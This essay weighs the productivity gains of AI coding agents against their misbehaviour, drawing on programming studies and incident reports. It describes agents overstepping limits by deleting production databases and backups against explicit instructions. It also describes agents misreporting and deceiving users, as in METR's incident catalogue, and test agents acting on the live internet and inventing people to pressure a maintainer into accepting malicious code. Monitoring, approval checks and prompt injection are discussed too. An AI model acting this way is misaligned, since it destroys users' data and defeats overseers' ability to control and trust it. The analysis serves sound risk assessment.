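# Weighing the benefits of current AI agents against their misbehaviour and against the risk from later systems

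## The decision and what enters into it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code shell or a database. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Unlike a chatbot, which produces answers for a person to read, an agent also issues commands that take effect. Companies use agents to write software, to help clinicians obtain insurance approvals and to trace faults in computer systems. Agents have also deleted records, entered other people's systems and misreported what they did. People who build, buy or regulate agents have to decide whether the benefits outweigh this damage. Today's use of agents might also raise the chance of a catastrophe with more capable systems later, a risk that is harder to include in the comparison.

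Suppose a company that rents out holiday homes keeps its bookings in a production database, the live database that the business runs on. Its engineers already use a coding agent to change this database, and one of them reads and approves each command before it runs. The company is thinking of dropping the approval step. This would save the engineers hours every week and let the agent work overnight. But one wrong command could erase the bookings, along with any backups the agent can access.

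A system can be more or less of an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, divides this property into four parts: how hard the system's goal is, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how much it does without supervision. Removing the approval step changes only the supervision, because the model, the task and the database stay the same.

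### Misbehaviour, error and misuse

Misbehaviour is an agent's action against the evident intention of its user or operator. For example, Nolan (2025) reported that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when all changes are supposed to stop, although its instructions required it to wait for human approval. A documented case of misbehaviour is an incident, even if nobody loses anything.

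An agent that merely fails at its task can destroy just as much. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told a coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. The agent's clean-up followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the deletion was an error, because the clean-up would have been harmless had the links been ordinary folders. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes another error, in which an agent running on the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

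Misuse, by contrast, starts with a person. Six government cyber agencies give an invented example in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), in which an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has the permissions to do both, so it applies the patch and deletes the logs, which destroys the evidence. Outsiders can get a similar result by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. The software developer Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems and worries more about prompt injection.

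Real cases can be harder to classify. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is not an official view, attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. On Chandler's account the deletion was misbehaviour even if a misunderstanding led to it, because the agent was forbidden to run such a command unasked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes a similar distinction between an overeager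 agent that oversteps its authority and one that makes an honest mistake about what a command will affect. It treats hijacked agents and models that pursue their own goals as separate categories.

The holiday-home company would lose the same bookings in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer labels on the test environment help prevent an error, though they do little to stop an agent that runs a forbidden command. To stop such an agent, the company needs a block that works whether or not the agent follows instructions, such as credentials that do not permit deletion.

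### Who decides what

The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into use and decides what it may access. Shavit and colleagues split the deployer's role between a "system deployer", who builds the product around the model, and a user, who sets the goal. Governments regulate or advise all of them.

Several companies' decisions contributed to the loss of PocketOS's database, which an AI coding agent deleted. Anthropic had trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor supplied the agent around it, and Railway, a cloud platform, hosted the database. Techzine reports that the agent was working in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system), hit a problem with its credentials, and used an access token that was intended for a narrow function but carried broad permissions. According to TechSpot's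 *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because a single call to Railway could wipe a storage volume without confirmation and the backups sat on that same volume. Better training, a narrower token, a confirmation step or a backup kept elsewhere might each have saved the data. Shavit and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty of assigning responsibility with the example of an agent that buys its user a plane ticket to Japan when asked to get ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The developer, deployer, user and airline could all have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others.

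A developer also shapes the deployer's choice through defaults. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August 2026 new sessions of the company's coding agent on most individual and team plans no longer ask before each action. Instead, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Users can switch modes, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The holiday-home company would go against its supplier's advice if it relied on the default for its database.

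It would also be going against official advice. Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, announced their advice on 1 May 2026 as guidance, so a firm that disregards it breaks no law.

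### Deployment as a matter of degree

Deployment means using an agent for real work, either inside the developer's company (internal deployment) or for customers (external deployment). Training and test runs do not count. Deployments vary in scale, access and oversight. An agent may serve a dozen people or a million. It may be limited to reading a database, or it may also propose changes or make them. A person may approve each step, approve only the irreversible ones, or review a log the next morning.

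Firms do use these intermediate settings. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68 per cent of them, the agent ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in. The main users were employees of the deploying organisation in 52 per cent of the systems and outside customers in 40 per cent. In interviews, teams said they started with their own staff because mistakes there did less harm and someone was around to catch them. About 43 per cent of the systems served hundreds of users, while 26 per cent served from tens of thousands to over a million a day. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the models were those of 2025, so the percentages describe careful early adopters more than the whole field in late 2026.

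Programmers, at least, have since given agents more autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent was working alone for longer. According to the company's later figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether, even before the default changed.

Approval also comes in degrees, since a person may approve a request without reading it. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accepted 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Shavit and colleagues had already warned that people who must approve many decisions quickly cannot give much thought to each.

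The company has more than two options. It could let the agent add columns but not drop tables, let it act alone on one minor database for three months, or keep requiring an engineer's approval for anything a backup could not undo. It can compare the benefits and risks of each.

### Expected net benefit

The introduction to the OpenAI paper gives an early test for this comparison. Shavit and colleagues write that agents can be a substantial boon so long as their benefits exceed "the cost of setting up and safely operating an agentic system". They do not claim that either the benefits or the risks are greater. The word "safely" covers both the cost of precautions and the harm that occurs despite them, and it helps to consider these separately.

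Expected net benefit is the gain over the next best alternative, minus the cost of controls, minus each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In symbols:

*E* = *G* − *C* − (*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *pₙLₙ*)

*G* is the value of the agent's work minus the net value of what would happen without it. That net value already subtracts the alternative's running costs and mistakes. Engineers also delete databases, so an agent should not be blamed for a risk that already existed.

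*C* covers what the deployer spends on limiting and monitoring the agent, including separate credentials, extra backups and logging. It can be substantial. Shavit and colleagues note that running a second copy of the model to review everything the first one writes may at least double the computing bill. The time an engineer spends on approvals could be counted in *C* or subtracted from *G*, but not both.

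Each *L* is a possible loss, and each *p* is the chance that it occurs over the period. The *p* terms depend on the degree of deployment, partly because small chances compound over long tasks. If every step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, a task of *n* steps goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent for ten steps and 9.5 per cent for a hundred. Real steps are not independent, and an agent may notice and fix a mistake, but compounding partly explains why so many firms keep runs short.

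To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose that an agent acting without approval saves the holiday-home company 60,000 dollars a year compared with an engineer who writes every change by hand, and that controls cost 10,000 dollars a year. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of wiping the database, which would cost the company 2 million dollars, the expected loss is 20,000 dollars a year. The expected net benefit is then 60,000 − 10,000 − 20,000, or 30,000 dollars a year. With the other figures fixed, the company breaks even if the yearly chance of a wipe is 2.5 per cent.

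### The choice of baseline

The calculation seems to favour dropping the approval only because it compares the agent with writing changes by hand. The company already has the agent, with an engineer approving each command, so that arrangement is the right comparison. Suppose it saves 45,000 dollars a year over handwork, costs the same 10,000 in other controls, and cuts the chance of a wiped database to 0.2 per cent, for an expected loss of 4,000. It is then worth 31,000 a year, and dropping the approval would lose the company 1,000 a year.

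This is why *G* refers to the next best alternative and not to doing nothing, or to whatever the firm did some years ago. The alternative may be a person, or ordinary software, which cannot improvise but may not need to for a repetitive task. The cyber agencies suggest that organisations also consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, in which case the best alternative is to stop doing the task. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 83 per cent of the practitioners who had evaluated alternatives preferred agents to software or human work. But their agents had already reached production or a pilot, so the figure would leave out teams that tried an agent and gave it up.

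A firm that already runs an agent is often choosing between a new model and the previous one. Upgrading can disrupt existing work. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that newer models broke workflows built around the behaviour of older ones, and they kept the old models running alongside the new.

A safety comparison needs a baseline, just as an economic one does. Anthropic tested whether its automated check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands and the check stopped 89 per cent. Willison finds the case against constant approvals convincing but points to the 11 per cent that the check would still let through. The testers, however, worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at stake. The study therefore doesn't provide a baseline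 for an engineer who reads each command before it touches her employer's live bookings.

### Where people disagree

People who accept the formula can still reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, and they do so over three questions.

Part of the dispute is about how large the gains and harms are now, a factual question that better measurement could in principle settle. If the chance that an agent acting without approval wipes a database is 0.5 per cent instead of 1, and nothing else changes, letting it act alone is worth 40,000 dollars a year, comfortably more than the supervised arrangement. Few firms know their own figure to within a factor of two. Estimates of the gains also differ, depending on whether one counts work produced or money earned.

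The comparison depends on whose losses are counted. A 30-hour outage followed the PocketOS deletion, and according to the OECD entry the harm, which included lost reservations and customer records, extended to the company's customers. Suppose a wiped database would cost the holiday-home company's guests and landlords a further million dollars that nobody repays. That million is an external cost, meaning a loss that falls on people other than the developer and deployer and that neither of them has to pay for. Counting it lowers the yearly value of the unsupervised agent from 30,000 dollars to 20,000, but that of the supervised one only from 31,000 to 29,000. A regulator who counts everyone's losses would therefore see a clear difference between two options that look nearly equal in the firm's own accounts. Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person or organisation should be accountable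 for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Someone would then have to include such losses in their own accounts, but the proposal leaves open who that would be.

People disagree about whether dangers from later systems belong in a decision about present ones. In TechRadar's *Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl*, the chief product officer of the software company Kantata argues that talk of catastrophe distracts firms from risks they already run, such as forgotten agents with live credentials. Others think a catastrophic loss should be counted even if its probability is very small. Shavit and colleagues left the matter out of their proposals and said plainly that their practices would not suffice against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Part of the disagreement is over which probability to use. The formula requires the added risk, which is the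 rise in the chance of catastrophe that this particular decision causes. A person may put the total chance high and still think that one company's booking database adds nothing to it. That is harder to say of a developer's decision to release a model to millions of users, where people disagree about whether the added risk is large enough to matter and whether anyone can estimate it.

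## What current agents contribute

Suppose the holiday-home company calculated its gain of 60,000 dollars a year by counting the hours its engineers would save. An hour saved is worth nothing until someone does something useful with it, and the company earns nothing extra until guests or landlords benefit. The gain *G* therefore depends on whether one measures the time a task takes, a worker's output, a firm's output or the benefit to society. From each of these measures to the next, the measured gains mostly shrink and the evidence gets thinner.

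The best data come from studies of programming, because programmers adopted agents early and leave dated records of nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

### Time saved on a task

Firms build agents mainly to save time. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80 per cent of practitioners with an agent in production or pilot use gave higher productivity as a reason for building it, and 72 per cent gave fewer hours of human work. Only 12 per cent mentioned reducing risk. Teams usually judged success by comparing the agent's completion time with the alternative's, and some said in interviews that agents taking minutes per request were still ten times faster than people. These are the builders' own accounts of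 tasks they had chosen to automate.

It is harder to overstate AI's benefits in a randomised trial, and the best-known one found that AI slowed people down. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers believed AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. Other trials had found speedups of 21 to 56 per cent, but on isolated tasks rather than large projects that the participants already knew well.

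The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

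METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks with the most to gain stayed out of the trial. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour probably also discouraged them. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Those who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR concluded that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

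Surveys avoid this difficulty but have others. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how it phrased the question.

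The two answers differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so her measured speed rises sharply. But the dashboard hardly matters to her project, and without AI she might never have built it.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

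The gap between speed and value matters for the company's decision. Working three times as fast means completing 200 per cent more tasks in the same time, but 1.4 to 2 times the value is an increase of 40 to 100 per cent, or between a fifth and a half of the apparent gain. If the company loses half the value of the saved hours in this way, the unsupervised agent brings in 30,000 dollars a year instead of 60,000, which only covers the 10,000 for controls and the 20,000 in expected losses. The supervised agent would still be worth 8,500 dollars a year.

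### Output of a worker

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and it is merged when it is added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

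That figure includes everything else that changed at the company over the year. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that, at the level of use in April 2026, output rose to 1.46 times what it had been before. Only about 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use.

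The estimated gain depends heavily on the statistical method. Averaged over all the months after adoption, it is 42 per cent in the simplest model and 22 per cent in one that allows for whatever affected the whole company in a given month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also found that 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as written by AI, so the comparison group was also benefiting from AI. Both seem to me fair reasons to doubt the lowest figures, but they don't show that the highest figure is correct.

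The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It set no limit on spending for the tools and had a lot of new code, so He and colleagues advise reading their results as an upper bound, not an industry average. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code projects that began in 2022 or later, and by 12 per cent in older ones, a rise statistically indistinguishable from zero. A firm whose agent mostly maintains an old booking system should probably expect a result closer to the 12 per cent.

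When managers announce a target, people may find ways to hit it without doing more work. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes rose faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But the longer pull requests may just contain wordier code, and they could not tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or ones introduced by AI. Human reviewers also looked at a smaller share of the code than before. He and colleagues say their checks are evidence against gaming but do not show what the added code was worth.

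Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured output in hours of engineering work instead of pull requests. For each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it had three leading AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce the result. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. This method accounts for differences in the size of pull requests, but it relies on the judgement of AI models, and it measures the effort of reproducing code, which can be large even for code that nobody needs.

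### From code to finished software

A pull request benefits users only once the software is released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked work through to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly one year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks. They chose developers from a year earlier because by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

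The researchers estimated the effects of autocomplete, of agents that work alongside a developer, and of agents that work alone. The table gives the rise in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agent alongside a developer | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
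| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Demirer and colleagues report a cumulative rise of 180 per cent in coding activity, which is the sum of the three effects on commits. The corresponding sums are about 50 per cent for projects and 30 per cent for releases. These totals combine separate estimates for partly different groups of people, so no single group of developers recorded a rise of 180 per cent. The effect on releases was 29 per cent for people who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and close to zero for those who took up GitHub's or OpenAI's. This difference may reflect the kind of developer each tool attracts.

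Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which every stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort. If the two are poor substitutes for each other, extra code piles up in front of the people who have to combine it, test it and decide to publish it. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results. With their fitted values, when the input to a stage grows by a factor *A*, its output grows by a factor

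*B* = 1 / ∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Substituting this for *A* in the formula gives a multiplier of 1.54 for files changed, compared with 1.51 in the data. Applying the formula to each of the four remaining stages in turn gives 1.09 for releases, compared with 1.10 in the data.

The formula also limits *B* to the cube root of 4, about 1.59, however large *A* becomes. After all five stages, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9 per cent. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20 per cent, so they must be doing more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues make the same point about pull requests, which some agents open by themselves. They describe the model as highly stylised, and the exact limit should not be taken seriously. But the model shows how a very large gain at one stage can lead to only a small gain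 in releases, and why the gap could narrow as agents take over later stages.

### Output and earnings of a firm

Companies are giving agents more to do. In a survey that Notion ran with Amplify and Vercel, the share of agent users who let their agents change data as well as read it rose from 52 to 90 per cent. The largest groups of respondents were founders and AI engineers, and companies that sell AI products have a commercial interest in the result.

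Managers can find it hard to show that the time agents save raises earnings, even when they believe it does. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes the technology chief of a sports company who struggles to keep his finance chief supportive because the benefits have been difficult to prove. His most effective argument was how much people lost when they hit a daily usage limit and had to stop. This is only one anecdote, but a plausible reason for the difficulty is that staff notice the saved time immediately, while the accounts change only if the firm sells more, cuts its costs or avoids hiring.

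Earnings can also understate the benefit. If every holiday-home company uses agents to cut its costs, competition may force them all to lower their fees. Their profits would then be the same as before, and the benefit would go to landlords and guests.

### Benefit to society

Consumer surplus is the difference between what users would be willing to pay and what they do pay. A free map app that saves someone an hour a week produces a large consumer surplus but no sales revenue. Counting releases does not measure this surplus, so it cannot establish whether the public is better off. Demirer and colleagues also examined whether anyone used the new software.

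The number of new apps has risen. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026, and new apps on Google's Android store recovered modestly after a long decline. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months stayed flat or fell. Demirer and colleagues measured this use by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads for Chrome and Android. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

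Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps did little for consumers. They reason that new hits, or many small successes, would have raised total use, and that apps that suited people better than the old ones would at least have found a modest audience. This last claim seems too strong, because a club treasurer who builds an app for her own members gets real value from it even if it never reaches ten ratings. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of value, particularly for free apps, and that they had barely a year of data since agents became widely available. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, which is the kind the holiday-home company's agent works on. The marketplace data are therefore good evidence that 180 per cent more commits did not bring anything close to 180 per cent more value, but they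 don't show how much value there was.

METR's survey comes closer to measuring surplus directly. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For someone on 10,000 dollars a month that is 2,900 dollars, far more than most subscriptions cost. METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, an AI model estimated the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire pay. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, since most of the value of their work goes to their employer. METR suggests asking employers instead and actually taking the tools away from some participants.

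Fortune (2025) reported a low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that AI will make only 4.6 per cent of tasks in the American economy more efficient. If those tasks account for the same share of costs, and AI makes each of them 30 per cent cheaper (a figure chosen for illustration), the whole economy saves about 1.4 per cent. Even halving their cost would save only 2.3 per cent. These results depend heavily on the 4.6 per cent figure, and Acemoglu's argument predates the agents of 2026. If agents can now do a fifth of all tasks, the same 30 per cent reduction would save 6 per cent.

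### Why sales of AI are a poor guide

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, reports that business spending on the most advanced AI systems grew by over 300 per cent in 2025. This growth does not prove that the systems are beneficial, although firms are unlikely to pay for something useless.

Revenue, though, is what buyers pay, and their gain is the value they receive beyond that. The company that He and colleagues studied spent 42 dollars per developer on Claude Code in July 2025 and 856 dollars in April 2026. Its spending per developer therefore grew about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer grew 1.7-fold. Anyone who saw only the sales would have badly overestimated the growth in output, let alone in value. Revenue can also fall while users gain, as when competition halves the price of an agent and people use it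 as much as before.

Repeat purchases show that buyers expect to benefit. That expectation is weaker evidence of actual benefit when a company's technology chief has told everyone to use the tools, or when users are wrong about whether the tools save them time, as in METR's first trial.

### The argument from delay

Those who expect large gains argue that the weak figures on releases and use may reflect a delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers did eventually raise productivity, but only in firms that also reorganised their work and trained their staff. A firm making these changes pays for the training and disruption before it sees the benefits, so its measured productivity can dip before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

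The company with the doubling target fits this account. Its output barely changed when the technology chief announced the target, and reached it only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12 per cent more at first and nearly twice as much after nine months of using the tools. Fear of errors may add to the delay in other firms. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60 per cent of business leaders admitted to slowing adoption because they worried about mistakes and malfunctions.

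Better models could produce the same pattern without any reorganisation. He et al. tested whether output jumped when new models came out, but they found an equally large jump after a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. They therefore could not separate the effect of practice from that of better technology. Demirer et al. found a clearer hint that better models matter by looking only at developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on this group declined and then levelled off over several months, and rose sharply once Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Steady learning would not produce that pattern. Under either explanation, an estimate from a firm's first few months with agents will probably be too low for its second year.

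Without a testable prediction, the argument can be used to excuse any disappointing figure indefinitely. If delay is the reason for the gap, releases and use should start to catch up with commits as firms move people from writing code to testing and selling it. By early 2026, use had not started to catch up. Reorganisation may also leave some limits in place. People have only so much time for apps, and Demirer and colleagues could not rule out that new software goes unused because users never find it.

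Acemoglu accepts that gains from any technology require reorganisation, complementary investment and training. He thinks firms that rush to automate will waste money on processes they should have left alone. He therefore agrees with the optimists that the gains will take time. They disagree about how many tasks AI can eventually improve, and current aggregate figures are consistent with both views.

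### The range that the evidence supports

For a software team that uses agents regularly, a gain of roughly 10 to 50 per cent in finished work per developer is defensible. The low end reflects the lower estimates for pull requests and work on older code. The high end reflects the main estimate of He and colleagues, from a company with unusually good conditions. The 30 per cent rise in releases falls in between. A threefold gain in speed or a 180 per cent rise in commits is the wrong value for *G*, because both figures include work that the team would not otherwise have thought worth doing, or that never reached a user.

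The range of possible benefits to society is much wider. Use of new consumer software has not measurably increased, so the benefit from that source may so far be near zero. Firms could already be saving a few per cent of the cost of the tasks concerned, or a good deal more. If the argument from delay is right, today's figures capture only the early part of the benefits.

Outside programming, a deployer has little evidence except its own records. The holiday-home company could count how many booking-system changes its engineers completed, and how many of those changes anyone used, in the three months before it brought in the agent and the three months after. It would learn more about its own *G* from those counts than from any of these studies.

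## How often agents misbehave and what it costs

The holiday-home company's calculation used invented figures for the yearly chance of a wiped database (1 per cent) and its cost (2 million dollars). To replace them with real figures, the company would need a count of incidents, the number of tasks those incidents came from, a scale of severity, and an estimate of how many incidents nobody noticed. Counts became plentiful in 2026, but the other three are scarce, and nobody can turn a count into a probability without them.

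### From a count to a probability

Suppose reviewers find *k* incidents in *N* tasks, and notice a share *d* of the incidents that really occur. The rate per task is then

*r* = *k* / (*d* × *N*)

If reviewers notice half of all incidents and find three in 10,000 tasks, the estimated rate is 6 in 10,000. It is better to estimate the rate separately for minor and serious incidents, partly because *d* differs between kinds of incident. Somebody always notices a missing database, but people may never notice a false line in a progress report.

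A company can hardly measure the rate of rare disasters from its own records. If its agent carries out 2,000 database tasks a year, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a wipe means about one wipe in 200,000 tasks. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent tasks without an incident, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. (If the rate were exactly 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no incident would be about *e*⁻³, or 5 per cent.) To show that wipes are rarer than one in 200,000 tasks, the company would need 600,000 clean tasks, which would take 300 years. After one clean year, it could conclude only that the rate is below about 3 in 2,000, and a rate of 3 in 2,000 would mean three wipes a year on average. The company therefore has to rely on estimates from people who have observed far more agents.

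### A catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR compiled them for a report on the risks from advanced AI in February and March 2026 and adds new ones as it finds them. It scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both scores have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the task, and the highest is for agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier, although seven of the 44 incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 itself.

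Twenty-five of the 44 incidents combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent did something that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if someone had applied it. The most severe cases came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning agents that run outside their developer's control. METR judged that these agents were far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

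METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests of what models can do. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened during real use. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from one OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in METR's assessment shared the last two cases anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

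Nobody can calculate a rate from these 44 incidents, because METR chose them for their interest and doesn't say how many tasks they came from. The same number would be alarming in a thousand tasks but would hardly affect a firm's decision in a billion. Comparisons between developers are just as unreliable. Anthropic's models account for most of the cases from public documents, but Anthropic may simply have documented more. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The collection includes no agent that successfully wiped its own logs, but such an agent would probably never have been included.

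The severity scale also measures losses poorly, because METR counts only deliberate acts. An agent that lies about a harmless shortcut gets a score, but one that destroys a customer's database by mistake does not. The scale suits METR's purpose, which is to find out how close agents are to escaping control, but the holiday-home company would need one that measures losses in dollars.

### A rate measured in a test

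The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of seven models in July 2026. In each run, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it thought that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

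Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took no such action in their 44 combined runs, though by the rule of thumb above, their true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

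Even these figures depend on the runs being independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. AISI's findings can therefore be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or a handful of connected episodes.

The 8 per cent does not carry over to ordinary use. AISI gave the agents a hacking task and internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with this kind of training needed the instruction. Customers cannot buy the models in the configurations AISI tested, and AISI had no clear indication of similar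 activity outside tests.

All of this suggests that the rate in ordinary work is much lower, though nobody knows by how much. AISI also reports that some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to do the task properly. Some of the conditions also occur in ordinary work. An engineer may well ask an agent to fix a fault that only an outside supplier can fix, and leave the agent connected to the internet overnight.

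### Larger counts

Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience tracks reported cases of AI systems acting outside human control. According to Hindustan Times, it counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, 8 per cent more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. People probably increased the amount of work they gave agents by more than 8 per cent over the same months, in which case the number of reported incidents per task fell. People were probably also more inclined to report anything odd during those 30 days, which included the first weeks of publicity about the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

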